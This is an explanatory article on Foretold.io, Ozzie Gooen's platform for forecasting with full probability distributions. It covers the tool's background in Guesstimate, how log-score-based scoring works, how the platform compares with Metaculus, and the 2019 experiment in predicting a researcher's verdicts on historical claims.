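# Foretold: Ozzie Gooen's platform for forecasting with full probability distributions

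## Before Foretold: Guesstimate and the case for forecasting with distributions

Foretold.io was an open-source website for forecasting quantities. Its users answered each question with a probability distribution over the possible answers, and the site stored those forecasts and scored them once someone entered the true value. The programmer Ozzie Gooen opened it as a semi-public beta in October 2019, almost four years after he released Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers. Foretold took its way of writing forecasts from Guesstimate.

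### What a distributional forecast contains

Suppose someone posts a parcel overseas and wants to know how many days it will take to arrive. A point forecast is a single number, such as 10 days. A yes-or-no forecast gives the probability of meeting a fixed threshold, such as a 95% chance that the parcel arrives within 20 days. A distributional forecast spreads probability over every possible delivery time, so people can later use it to find the probability for any threshold.

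There are two common ways to draw a distribution. The density is a curve whose height shows how concentrated the probability is around each value. The area under it between day 8 and day 12 is the chance that the parcel arrives in that window, and the whole area is 1. The height is a probability per day, so it would change if the forecaster counted in hours. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability that the answer is at or below each value, and rises from 0 to 1. A 90% interval contains 90% of the probability. It usually leaves 5% on each side, so its ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, where the CDF reaches 0.05 and 0.95.

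Guesstimate users don't have to draw a distribution. They type a range such as "5 to 20", and the software fits a curve to it. *Input Types*, a page of Guesstimate's documentation, says that for a lognormal distribution, the left number is the 5th percentile and the right number is the 95th. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities such as the time a task takes, which can't fall below zero and is sometimes much longer than expected.

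The logarithms of 5 and 20 are 1.61 and 3.00, and their midpoint is 2.30, the logarithm of 10, so the median is 10 days. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The interval is therefore 3.29 standard deviations wide, and the standard deviation on the log scale is ln(4)/3.29, or about 0.42. The median and this standard deviation determine the entire curve. It peaks a little after day 8, its mean is about 11 days, and the parcel has a 67% chance of arriving by day 12.

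Guesstimate can also read "5 to 20" as a normal or uniform distribution. The normal distribution is symmetrical around 12.5 and again puts 90% of the probability inside the range. The uniform distribution treats 5 and 20 as hard limits, so it gives zero probability to the parcel arriving on day 21.

### A score for the whole curve

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a continuous quantity, such as a delivery time, it uses the probability density at the actual value instead. Higher is better, though some statisticians put a minus sign in front, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* does, and then lower is better. With base 2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and a forecaster who leads by one bit gave twice the density to the true answer. Switching from days to hours changes everyone's score by the same amount,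 so the difference between two forecasters' scores is more informative than either score alone.

A forecast of "5 to 20" days and a more cautious forecast of "1 to 100" both have a median of 10 days. The cautious forecast has a log-standard-deviation of 1.40, more than three times that of the first.

| Parcel arrives on | Density under "5 to 20" | Density under "1 to 100" | Narrow forecast's lead |
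|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | 0.072 | 0.024 | +1.6 bits |
| Day 60 | 0.0000019 | 0.0021 | −10.1 bits |

The narrow forecast gains a little when it is roughly right and loses a lot when it is badly wrong, because it gave a wait beyond 60 days a chance of about one in 94,000, while the cautious forecast gave it 10%. The two forecasts tie at about 5.04 days and 19.8 days, so in this pairing the narrow one scores better in almost exactly the cases where the answer falls inside its interval.

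Under the log score, forecasters earn the most points on average by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the answer to a yes-or-no question is 70% likely to be yes. If the score were just the probability placed on the outcome, reporting a probability p for yes would earn 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average. That rises until p reaches 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain. Under the log score, the average is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, its slope is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting 70%.

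The same holds for curves. If a forecaster believes a density p and reports a density q, the expected loss is the average of log(p/q) under p. This quantity, the relative entropy, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two curves match. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. In the parcel example, an overconfident forecaster who believes "1 to 100" but reports "5 to 20" loses about 5.5 bits per question on average, while an underconfident one who believes "5 to 20" but reports "1 to 100" loses about 1.1.

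The drawback, as scoringrules notes, is that the log score depends only on the density at the value that occurred, so a forecast gets no credit for concentrating its probability close to that value. Other proper scores do take distance into account. The choice among proper scores came up again when Gooen designed Foretold's scoring.

### Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers

Gooen quit a job to build Guesstimate and spent about four months on it. Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016) dates the launch to the last day of 2015, while a timeline from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Gooen later founded, lists it under 2016. People could already calculate with probability distributions, but mostly through costly Excel plugins or statistical packages that took a long time to learn. Guesstimate was free and open source, and it ran in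 a browser.

A Guesstimate model is a grid of named cells linked by formulas. Each cell's value can be an ordinary number or a range. For each range, the software draws 5,000 random samples, according to Guesstimate's *Distributions* page, and it applies formulas to the samples one by one. If two independent cells each hold "5 to 20", their product is a set of 5,000 values with a median near 100 and a 90% interval of roughly 38 to 267. Multiplying the ends of the ranges would give 25 to 400, which is too wide because both quantities would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. The documentation's example estimates the number of piano tuners in Boston. The most popular public model, according to Guesstimate, estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool.

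The essay *Making better estimates with scarce information* favours intervals over single numbers but finds that the difference matters only when uncertainty is high. Suppose a budget of $1,000 buys items at an uncertain price. If the price is "5 to 20" dollars, dividing the budget by the average price gives 91 items, while the true average over all the possible prices is 109, an error most people could accept. If the price is "1 to 100" dollars, the same shortcut gives 38 items, while the true average is 266, because the budget buys so many items when the price is low. The shortcut is exact for products of independent quantities, because the average of the product equals the product of the averages.

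Distributions also expose weak assumptions. One of the first Guesstimate models recreated a published estimate of how much influence a British politician has. An early reader objected that the final interval looked far too narrow and that some inputs had no range. Gooen agreed about the interval and suggested that the original estimate may have included too little uncertainty, which nobody had noticed when it was an article.

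### Do distributions make people less overconfident?

Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that spelling out a distribution improves the forecaster's judgement. People asked for 90% intervals tend to give ranges that are much too narrow, and having to assign a probability to every possible outcome might make them consider the ones they had ignored.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge found strong support for this in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). They asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to predict the high temperature one month ahead. When participants stated a 90% interval, it contained the true temperature 74% of the time. When the same people divided 100% among a series of temperature bands, the 90% intervals implied by their answers contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, with different people in each group, the figures were 29% and 74%. The centres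 of the intervals were no closer to the truth, so participants had not become better at guessing the temperature.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the comparison was flawed because people shown a row of bands may feel obliged to put something in each, even those they consider impossible, which alone would widen the implied interval. So they measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Across ten preregistered studies with more than 11,000 participants, people gave a best guess about a coming sports result or about other respondents' preferences. Depending on the study, a random group also built a distribution, while others gave a 90% interval, did a different exercise or did nothing more. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess and estimated the chance that it was right or close to right.

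The authors expected to confirm the earlier finding but found the opposite. Building a distribution usually made people slightly more confident. In the two basketball studies, people who built one rated their chance of being within five points of a team's score about five percentage points higher than people who only made a guess. Participants were overconfident in every condition. In one football study, they estimated a 61% chance that their guesses were within five points, but 38% of the guesses were.

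Hu and Simmons attribute the effect to assigning probabilities. Most participants gave more than half of the total probability to the three bands nearest their own guess, and seeing this may have persuaded them that they had been right. Just ticking the bands that seemed possible did not raise confidence. The suspected flaw also appeared when people first ticked the possible bands and then built a distribution, as over 60% of them put probability on bands they had left unticked.

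Because of one detail of the notation, I hesitate to say that this hurts the case for a forecasting site less than the headline suggests.

A site scores only the curve that a forecaster submits, so private confidence in a best guess doesn't affect the score. By that measure wider intervals are an improvement, even if people widened them out of a sense of duty, and Hu and Simmons mostly found wider intervals too. But a forecaster who types "5 to 20" names a 5th and a 95th percentile without ever seeing a row of bands. Haran and colleagues also tested that format, and its intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time, no better than an ordinary 90% interval.

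In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) found in four experiments that people's distributions are too narrow even when they build them band by band. One question in the paper's 2023 manuscript concerns the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. A good forecast has to be wide enough to cover both the variation among workers and the forecaster's uncertainty about the typical commute. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, so they left no room for the forecasters' own uncertainty, even though the forecasters knew that they lacked knowledge.

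The argument for distributions therefore rests mainly on what they let others calculate and score, rather than on any improvement in the forecaster's thinking. Forecasters might benefit more with practice. The participants in Hu and Simmons's studies were online volunteers without special expertise who made at most four predictions each, and the rise in confidence was largest on the first. The studies did not test people who see their log scores over dozens of questions.

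### From estimates to predictions of a judge

Guesstimate could not supply that feedback because it had no scores and no resolution, the step at which someone enters the true answer to a question. A user could estimate that a project would take "5 to 20" weeks and never learn from the tool whether the estimate was accurate. When a reader asked at the launch whether overconfident users could calibrate themselves over time, Gooen replied that this was the plan, but that a lot of other statistical work had to come first.

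According to QURI's timeline, Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in 2018 and began researching forecasting there. That November, in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) proposed a use for forecasts beyond elections and economic figures. Many questions worth asking, such as how good a research paper is or how much a project is worth, have no public answer. A careful person can study such a question and reach a judgement, but there are few people who can do this well.

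In Gooen's example, a trusted reviewer named Samantha rates papers from 1 to 10. Forecasters spend a month predicting her ratings of 100 papers, giving a distribution over the possible ratings for each one. Samantha then reviews ten papers chosen at random, and the forecasters are scored on those. Since nobody knows in advance which ten will be chosen, forecasters have reason to be honest and careful about all 100. The other 90 papers end up with a forecast of Samantha's rating, and the results on the ten she reviewed show how far to trust those forecasts. Samantha can also be more thorough. Gooen imagined a reviewer spending 40 hours on each selected paper instead of the usual 4, which keeps the total workload the same because only one paper in ten is reviewed.

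Gooen called this wider coverage "scaling" and kept "amplification" for improvements to the evaluator's own work, for instance when forecasters write up arguments that save Samantha time. Later work on Foretold used "amplification" for the whole arrangement. The post acknowledges some of the dangers. Forecasters who learn which arguments Samantha likes could make the ratings less accurate by appealing to them. Checking the forecasts that look doubtful may be more efficient than checking a random sample, but it gives forecasters a reason to concentrate on the ones they expect to be checked. The system can also be no better than the evaluator, because forecasters are only trying to predict her verdict.

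Gooen credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the research organisation Ought with very similar proposals. Within a day of Gooen's post, the economist Robin Hanson published a scheme for betting on how historians would someday rank scientific papers. Hanson wanted to use markets, but Gooen doubted they would scale. Gooen had not seen anyone subsidise prediction markets well for even a few dozen useful quantities, and a system of this kind would need thousands. To Gooen, it seemed cheaper to let people just state their probabilities. Gooen was already experimenting with a small application for collecting forecasts, and planned to invite people gradually and see what worked.

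## How Foretold worked at its launch in 2019

Gooen (2019) presented the site on 16 October in *Introducing Foretold.io*, written for readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. He described it as a general-purpose prediction registry, software that stores questions, forecasts, answers and scores. It had only a few public communities, and visitors had to log in to see any activity. People had used it for personal questions, internal forecasts at the Future of Humanity Institute, a few small experiments, and a tournament on the results of an upcoming survey of effective altruists.

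### From a typed range to a stored curve

Each question on Foretold belonged to a public or private community, and the question's creator could later move it to another one. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that ran internal forecasts, and almost all of them had built their own setups in Google Docs. The lack of easy private groups seemed to be one of the main things holding them back.

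Someone who wanted forecasts of the parcel's delivery time would write the question, and each forecaster would type a range such as "5 to 20" into an editor Gooen adapted from Guesstimate's. Foretold saved each forecast as a CDF. The distribution could have any shape, so a forecaster who expected the parcel either to arrive within a week or to sit in customs for a month could submit one with two peaks. According to Gooen, most other forecasting tools accepted only yes-or-no and multiple-choice forecasts or fairly simple distributions.

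In *guesstimator library* (2019), a runnable online notebook, Gooen published code that converts a forecaster's typed text into a curve. With the notebook's settings, the code draws 10,000 random samples from that text, smooths them and produces a cumulative distribution function (CDF) with 1,000 points.

Ought's *Source code for ergo.platforms.foretold* shows the format of those points. It is part of Ergo, a Python library that could read forecasts from Foretold and submit new ones. A forecast consists of two lists of equal length, "xs" for values of the quantity and "ys" for the height of the CDF at each value. Ergo can submit at most 1,000 points per forecast.

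Ergo can also build the lists from a set of samples. Take 20 simulated delivery times, the shortest 4 days and the longest 24. To make a five-point curve, Ergo divides that span into four bins of equal width and counts the samples in each. If the counts are 8, 7, 3 and 2, the bins hold 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of the probability. Ergo starts the curve at zero and adds up these shares from left to right:

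| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xs (days) | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| ys (probability of arrival by then) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |

To find a percentile, Ergo connects the points with straight lines and finds where the curve reaches that percentile. The median is where the curve reaches 0.50, which is between day 9 and day 14. The curve rises by 0.35 between those two points and reaches 0.50 after rising by 0.10, so the median is 2/7 of the way along, at about 10.4 days. Ergo can draw a random sample in the same way, by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and finding the day on which the curve reaches it. A programmer could therefore use a group's forecast on Foretold as an input to a larger model.

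With the histogram method, the curve stops at the largest sample, so the forecast above gives no probability to an arrival on day 25 and would receive an infinite penalty under a plain log score if the parcel arrived then. The bins also become too coarse when a distribution has a long tail. Ergo makes 20 points by default, and the largest of 5,000 samples from "1 to 100" is typically around 1,600 days, so each bin is about 85 days wide and the first holds about 94% of the probability. The submitted curve would be almost flat over the period in which the parcel is likely to arrive. A user could avoid most of this coarseness by asking for more points.

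### The aggregate, the answer and the bots

As forecasts came in, the site combined them into an aggregate that forecasters could see. In a 2019 experiment on Foretold, *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the organisers calculated the final aggregate by averaging all the forecasters' last predictions. An average reflects each forecaster's uncertainty. For example, if four people forecast a wait of "5 to 20" days and a fifth forecasts "1 to 100", the average gives a 2% chance of a wait beyond 60 days, nearly all of it from the fifth person.

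Eventually someone resolved the question by entering an answer, or cancelled it. The answer could be a number or a distribution, which suited questions that an evaluator had researched without becoming certain. Foretold stored the answer much like a forecast. In *Bug with Prediction Analysis?* (2019), a notebook by Nuño Sempere, a single request returns records of a user's forecast, the aggregate posted by a bot, and the resolution, all for one question. Each record contains xs and ys lists.

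Sempere's request went through Foretold's application programming interface (API), which let other programs use the site directly. It used GraphQL, a language in which a program lists the data it wants back. The website ran on the same API, so outside programs were not limited to a reduced version. Jacob Lagerros, one of the people running forecasting experiments on the site, created a question in *bot tips* (Lagerros, 2019) with a short command that contained little more than the question's name, the type of answer and the community's identifier.

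Users could also create bots, which Foretold scored individually, so they could test a simple statistical model against people on the same questions. Gooen hoped that programmers would use the API to write and resolve questions, set up whole experiments automatically and build dashboards of useful forecasts, but warned that this part of the site was still early.

Foretold later added "notebooks", which made it easier to ask many related questions. According to the project's README, the introductory page of its code repository, users could combine text with tables of forecasts in these notebooks. For example, each row might be a country and each column a year, with a distribution in every cell. In March and April 2020, Gooen published several scripts for generating tables of Foretold variables, including one for Ought.

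### How Foretold scored a forecast

Foretold's scoring code was a separate package. According to its README, *Prediction Analysis Library*, every score requires a forecast and a resolution of similar types, and some scores also require a "market prediction". Foretold had no market, and Sempere used the aggregate for this input. Gooen tested both kinds of score, named "NonMarketScore" and "MarketScore", in *Prediction Analysis Tests* (2019).

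The library's README and tests don't give the exact scoring formula, though Lagerros wrote a "Derivation of the Foretold Scoring Rule" for the collection *Foretold scoring* (2019). The organisers of the 2019 experiment described the rule as a version of the log score, with 0 as a perfect result. They compared a score of −0.5 to giving 70% to something that then happened. The scores were probably in bits, since a 70% forecast would score −0.51 with base 2 logarithms and −0.36 with natural logarithms.

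Gooen's test cases show what the library had to handle. Applying the standard log score to them gives an idea of the results, although Foretold's own numbers may have differed. In the simplest case, a forecaster gives a yes-or-no question a 37.5% chance of yes, the aggregate gives 27.5%, and the answer is no. The forecaster gave the correct answer 62.5% and the aggregate gave it 72.5%, so the forecaster's score is 0.21 bits worse than the aggregate's.

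In another test, the answer is the number 3.0. The forecaster's CDF has these points:

- xs: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- ys: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8

The density at a value is the slope of the CDF there. On both sides of 3, the forecaster's curve rises by 0.1 per unit. The aggregate's curve passes through 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 at the values 2, 3 and 4, so it rises by 0.01 per unit. The forecaster gave ten times as much density to the right answer, and so leads by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

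When the answer is a distribution instead of a single value, the natural extension of the log score is to calculate it at every possible value and average the results, weighting each value by its density in the resolution. If r is the resolution's density and q is the forecast's, this average is ∫ r log q. The highest possible average depends on how spread out the resolution is. Subtracting that maximum gives −∫ r log(r/q), the negative of the relative entropy, so a forecast that matches the resolution exactly scores 0.

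This fits the organisers' description of 0 as a perfect score, and QURI later included relative entropy among the scoring functions of its Squiggle language. Scoring the density at a single number would not fit that description, because a curve can be made as high as you like by narrowing it, so there would be no perfect score.

If the forecaster's five-point curve above is also the resolution, the forecaster scores 0. The aggregate from the same test scores about −1.4 bits if the probability below 1 counts as one band and the probability above 5 as another. Gooen's actual test of a distribution used a different aggregate, which gave no probability to values between 1 and 4. The resolution put 30% there, so the plain formula gives that aggregate a score of minus infinity. Any working version must handle such gaps, especially when curves come from a limited number of samples.

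In November 2019, Sempere's notebook scored a real user's forecast against a distribution and returned a positive number. A comment in the code reads "Why is this positive?" If MarketScore was the forecaster's score minus the aggregate's, a positive number would mean that the forecaster had done better, even though neither score could be above 0. The notebook doesn't answer the question, but the comment suggests that the rule was hard to interpret even for someone who could run the code. The experiment's organisers also acknowledged, in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, that they had much work to do on explaining the setup to participants.

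They also advised averaging a forecast with a wide uniform distribution to avoid very large losses. In the parcel example, a forecaster could give 90% of the weight to "5 to 20" and 10% to a flat distribution from 0 to 100 days. This mixture scores only 0.13 bits worse than the original forecast if the parcel arrives on day 12, and about 9 bits better if it arrives on day 60.

The library could also score a user over a period of time by averaging the scores of a series of forecasts, so a good forecast made early could count for longer.

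### Foretold and Metaculus

Readers of the announcement wanted to know how Foretold would differ from Metaculus, an established forecasting site with an active community. Gooen was reluctant to list every difference, because both sites were changing and the comparison might be biased, but described each site's general approach. Metaculus had one polished process for one long list of questions, while Foretold was for trying out different ways of forecasting and made it easy to set up a private group with its own questions. Gooen acknowledged a drawback of separate communities, which was that they did little to direct forecasters towards a central set of valuable questions, and suggested that anyone mainly interested in the questions on Metaculus should probably forecast there.

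Everyone with access to a Foretold community could see all of its predictions, while Metaculus hid predictions from forecasters. Gooen thought either approach could be better, depending on how a group worked. Visible predictions let people learn from each other and spot mistakes, but make copying easy.

The scoring rule affects how much forecasters gain by copying the group's combined forecast. If Foretold subtracted the combined forecast's score from the forecaster's, an exact copy would score zero. On Metaculus, copying can get a decent score because the combined forecast is better than most individual ones. Many tournament questions there now begin with a period in which the site hides the combined forecast.

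According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's basic score for numerical questions is currently the log score, with natural logarithms. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast, so nobody can receive an infinite penalty for an answer within the question's range. Foretold's experimenters recommended a similar hedge, but forecasters on Metaculus don't have to remember to add it.

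Metaculus scores answers outside a question's range differently. If the parcel question covers 0 to 50 days and the parcel takes 60, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been whether the parcel would take more than 50 days. A forecast of "1 to 100" gives that outcome about a 12.5% chance, and it would get the same score if the parcel took 300 days.

Metaculus turns the log score into two figures that forecasters see:

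- **Baseline score:** This compares a forecast with a flat distribution, which scores 0. On numerical questions, it can range from −230 to +183.
- **Peer score:** This is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, or by 50 on numerical questions, judging by the limits of ±408 that Metaculus gives for them. If only two people forecast the parcel, one with "5 to 20" and the other with "1 to 100", and it arrives on day 12, they get about +56 and −56, ignoring the uniform layer and assuming that both forecasts stood for the whole period.

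Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, unlike scores relative to an aggregate, which may not. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open and gives people 0 for any time before their first forecast. Its combined forecast is a median that takes time into account, so one unusual forecast affects it less than it would affect an average. If the five parcel forecasts above have equal weight, the median chance of a wait beyond 60 days is one in 94,000 instead of 2%.

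### Funding and the decision to build a new site

Gooen wrote in the announcement that he built a new platform instead of adding these features to a site that already had users because, in his experience, it was very hard to join a group and get it to change its priorities dramatically. Foretold needed substantial new features, and he had an ambitious plan for more. He was in touch with several other forecasting projects, but most of them concentrated on research in a particular field rather than on software.

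The choice let Gooen build for a fairly specific user. In a later discussion of tools for personal predictions, Gooen said Foretold's main aim was to support experiments and projects with 2 to 100 forecasters. People recording private predictions want to do it in seconds, while a group needs carefully written questions, because changing a question after people have answered it causes confusion.

Foretold had raised $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. By the launch, Gooen had spent about $25,000 of it, mostly on contractors for programming and design. The site was free to use, and researchers who wanted something different could copy the code and run their own version. Gooen planned for a nonprofit to support Foretold in the long term, and was looking for engineers and people willing to run tournaments on important topics.

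## The 2019 experiment in predicting a researcher's conclusions

On the day Gooen announced Foretold, forecasters on the site could start predicting what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about a history of the Industrial Revolution. Van Nostrand writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she investigates some of a book's claims to decide how much to trust it. Even a quick check takes hours. In the experiment, she had the same role as Samantha, the reviewer in Gooen's earlier example. Forecasters would predict her verdict on every claim, and she would investigate only a random sample.

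The organisers called this amplification after Iterated Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI, which inspired it. In that proposal, a person answers hard questions slowly with the help of many copies of an AI model, and developers train a new model to predict those answers. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. The 2019 experiment put human forecasters in the model's place and ran a single cycle. The organisers wrote in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that they hoped for a method that could soon help with research, grantmaking and hiring.

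### Two trials on the fall of Rome

The organisers had already run two trials with about a tenth of the forecasting effort. *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), Van Nostrand's account of the August trial, covers Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and describes repeated trouble with wording. One question was whether the burden of disease in Roman cities was "very high". She expected to settle it in two minutes, but couldn't say what separates "high" from "very high", and answered 60–90%. She also misread Harper's claim about population growth and asked forecasters about something close to its opposite, a mistake she noticed only when writing up the results.

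For the other trial, on Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, she spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question. Some forecasts were too wide to be of much use. For the claim that almost no new coins reached Britain from the early fifth century, the forecasters predicted that she would assign a probability between 31.6% and 94%. In *Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), she wrote that the predictions so far "haven't been very accurate", and the organisers agreed.

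### From ten claims to eight verdicts

For the main round, Van Nostrand took ten claims from David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus* and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's laws favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. Another concerned the average French wage before the Industrial Revolution as a percentage of the British wage. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate, which the organisers called her prior.

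Most of the answers were distributions over the range from 0% to 100%. Each point in that range was a level of confidence that Van Nostrand might have in the claim after ten hours of research. In the second Rome trial, for example, she expected to end up 68–92% confident that a summary fairly described the views of the historian Walter Goffart. The width of that range reflects her uncertainty about how confident she would be.

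The forecasters predicted the distribution Van Nostrand would submit after researching a claim for about 45 minutes, and could post comments with their evidence. Before she began, the organisers removed every probability and general opinion from the comments. One forecaster had written that the claim about British law seemed more likely true than not, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch's power. Van Nostrand saw only the part about those two events.

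She then picked eight of the ten claims with a random number generator and investigated them for six hours in total, spending less time on those with obvious answers. After submitting her verdicts she could read all the forecasts and change her mind, but she never did.

Checking eight claims out of ten saves an evaluator very little work. The organisers argued that the same design could cover 100 claims if the rewards rose in proportion. If Van Nostrand checked eight of 100, the chance that a forecast would earn money would fall from 80% to 8%. The most a forecaster could win on one question would have to rise from $65 to $650 to keep the same incentive to work on each claim.

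### Who made the forecasts

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters, whom they called "network-adjacent", from a mailing list of people they had met through effective altruist events and other forecasting sites. Some had the skill of top tournament forecasters, while others were comfortable with numbers but had less practice. Each received a fixed sum plus a bonus that depended on how far they beat the combined forecast, with more money at stake on the important claims.

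After that round, the organisers ran a slightly different version with workers from Positly, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. The workers earned about $15 an hour, and the best three could each earn another $35. The organisers chose this simpler scheme because, as far as they knew, none of the workers had forecast before.

### How close the forecasts came

According to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the network-adjacent group's combined forecast had an average log score of about −0.5. The crowdworkers' combined forecast and Van Nostrand's priors both scored about −4. With a base-2 logarithm, −0.5 is like giving 70% to a yes-or-no outcome that then happens, and −4 is like giving it about 6%, which the organisers rounded to 5%. One of them later wrote the rule with a natural logarithm, but the scores would then correspond to 61% and 2%.

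These equivalents are loose, because the forecasts and the verdicts were both curves. Bell curves give a better idea, if Foretold's score was the relative entropy, as its perfect score of 0 suggests. Suppose Van Nostrand's verdict is "68 to 92". A forecast of the same width scores −0.5 if its centre is 6 percentage points off, and −4 if it is 17 points off. A forecast of "76 to 84" has exactly the right centre but also scores about −4, because it is overconfident, with only a third of the verdict's width.

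Overconfidence probably explains much of the gap. Someone who knew nothing and spread probability evenly from 0% to 100% would score −1.7 against a verdict of "68 to 92", well above the crowdworkers' average. That flat forecast falls to −4 only when the verdict is about 5 points wide, and Van Nostrand's verdicts on whether claims were true in the second Rome trial were roughly 15 to 29 points wide. The network-adjacent group's −0.5 is good even compared with a flat forecast, but comparing it with −4 exaggerates how good it was.

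Most of the network-adjacent group's improvement on the priors came from the first two predictions on each question. The organisers measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score each new prediction covered, so a move from −4 to −2 counted as much as one from −2 to −1. They suggested three possible reasons for the early gains:

- One of the best forecasters was also the first to answer most questions.
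- The predictions helped mainly by adding uncertainty, and averaging two or three curves was enough for that.
- Later forecasters could see the combined forecast and stayed too close to it.

The first two are plausible together because of how averaging works. The average of two curves is always at least half as high as either one, so it can score at most one bit worse than the better of them. If one forecast scores −4 and the other −0.5, their average scores −1.5 or better. Averaging an overconfident forecast with a single sensible, wide one can therefore recover most of the lost score, which leaves little for a crowd to improve. The crowdworkers' predictions never reliably improved the combined forecast.

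### Costs and benefits

The organisers had set out to see whether forecasters could predict Van Nostrand at all. When the results looked good, they also estimated whether the forecasts had been worth the expense, with this formula:

benefit/cost ratio = (forecasters' information gain ÷ evaluator's information gain) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ evaluator's cost)

The organisers estimated the costs by surveying the participants afterwards and building a model in Guesstimate. The model included the value of people's time and of the good they might otherwise have done with it, but left out the organisers' own work. Getting a combined forecast from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand, so the ratio could exceed 1 only if the forecasters supplied over 20% more information than she did.

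To measure information, the organisers treated the mean of Van Nostrand's verdict as the true answer. They compared the probability density at that value in her prior, the combined forecast and the verdict itself. The example below uses bell curves and a verdict of "68 to 92", which has a mean of 80%. The prior and the forecasts are invented.

| Distribution | Density at 80% | Gain over the prior | Share of evaluator's gain | Benefit/cost ratio at 120% cost |
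|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, "50 to 80" | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined forecast, "62 to 94" | 0.040 | 1.8 bits | 80% | 0.67 |
| Exact copy of the verdict, "68 to 92" | 0.055 | 2.3 bits | 100% | 0.83 |
| Narrow forecast, "76 to 84" | 0.164 | 3.9 bits | 170% | 1.41 |

After weighting the claims by importance, the organisers put the network-adjacent group's ratio at 72% or 73%. Multiplying this by the cost of 120% gives the group's share of Van Nostrand's information gain, about 87%. The crowdworkers' share was negative, because their combined forecast put less probability density on the means of her verdicts than her priors did. The crowdworkers still had a very slightly better average log score than the priors, which puzzled the organisers. Their best guess was that the crowd's extra uncertainty matched the overall shape of her verdicts better, which the cost calculation ignores.

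A reader pointed out that this measure rewards forecasters for concentrating probability near the mean of Van Nostrand's distribution, although their task was to match the whole distribution. As the last two rows of the table show, forecasters who matched it perfectly would have had a ratio of only 0.83, while the narrow forecast that scores about −4 under the relative entropy would have looked like good value for money. An organiser replied that Van Nostrand's distribution was itself an estimate of some correct value, so it made sense to ask who had estimated that value better. This justifies scoring her and the forecasters against the same number, but taking that number from her own distribution assumes that she was right on average.

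Another reader questioned whether the forecasters were easier to replace than Van Nostrand. If they were also generalist researchers and spent as long on a claim as she did, hiring more of them would not obviously scale. The organisers estimated that forecasting took between 10 and 70 minutes per claim, 30 on average. One organiser answered that the opportunity cost of the time matters more than the number of minutes, and that being able to split the work among people working in parallel is useful even if they take longer.

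The point about parallel work is sound when an answer is urgent or the evaluator has no more hours to give. The point about opportunity cost helps only if forecasters become cheaper or the evaluator's time is worth more, because the 120% already includes opportunity cost. The organisers had such evaluators in mind and considered Van Nostrand's time fairly inexpensive. If her time had been worth twice as much and nothing else had changed, the cost would have fallen to 60% and the ratio would have risen to about 1.45. However, forecasters might not predict a more specialised evaluator equally well.

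One commenter suggested a simpler alternative, which was to hire ten people to research ten questions each and pay them according to the quality of their work, since judging research is usually easier than doing it. An employer could then reward clear explanations, or a good argument that the employer is biased, neither of which raises a forecaster's score. The reply was that forecasters can learn from a visible combined forecast and that a standard process produces statistics that help people improve it, though forecasting of this kind would probably be relatively expensive in the short term.

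### How far to trust the result

The organisers described the project as an exploration and made several decisions as they went along. They had not planned a comparison group, and added the crowdworkers only after the first round. The crowdworkers put in less effort and didn't know that Van Nostrand had written the questions and would answer them, so they had no particular person to predict. None of them used the more flexible distributions that help avoid large losses. It is therefore hard to tell whether forecasting experience caused the gap between the groups.

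Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups than the unequal conditions, although eight claims are too few to rule it out. The network-adjacent group scored higher on every claim. If the groups had been equally good and the claims independent, one group or the other would have scored higher on all eight only once in 128 times. The claims were not fully independent, because they came from one book and one evaluator. The organisers also plotted 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' average scores over time, which overlapped for 80–90% of the period. This overlap makes the difference look weaker than it was, because both groups answered the same questions and some questions were harder for everyone.

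The organisers doubled the network-adjacent group's payments after seeing the results, because the original scheme had been too harsh. Forecasters couldn't have known this in advance, so it didn't affect their accuracy, but the higher sum is the better guide to what a repeat would cost.

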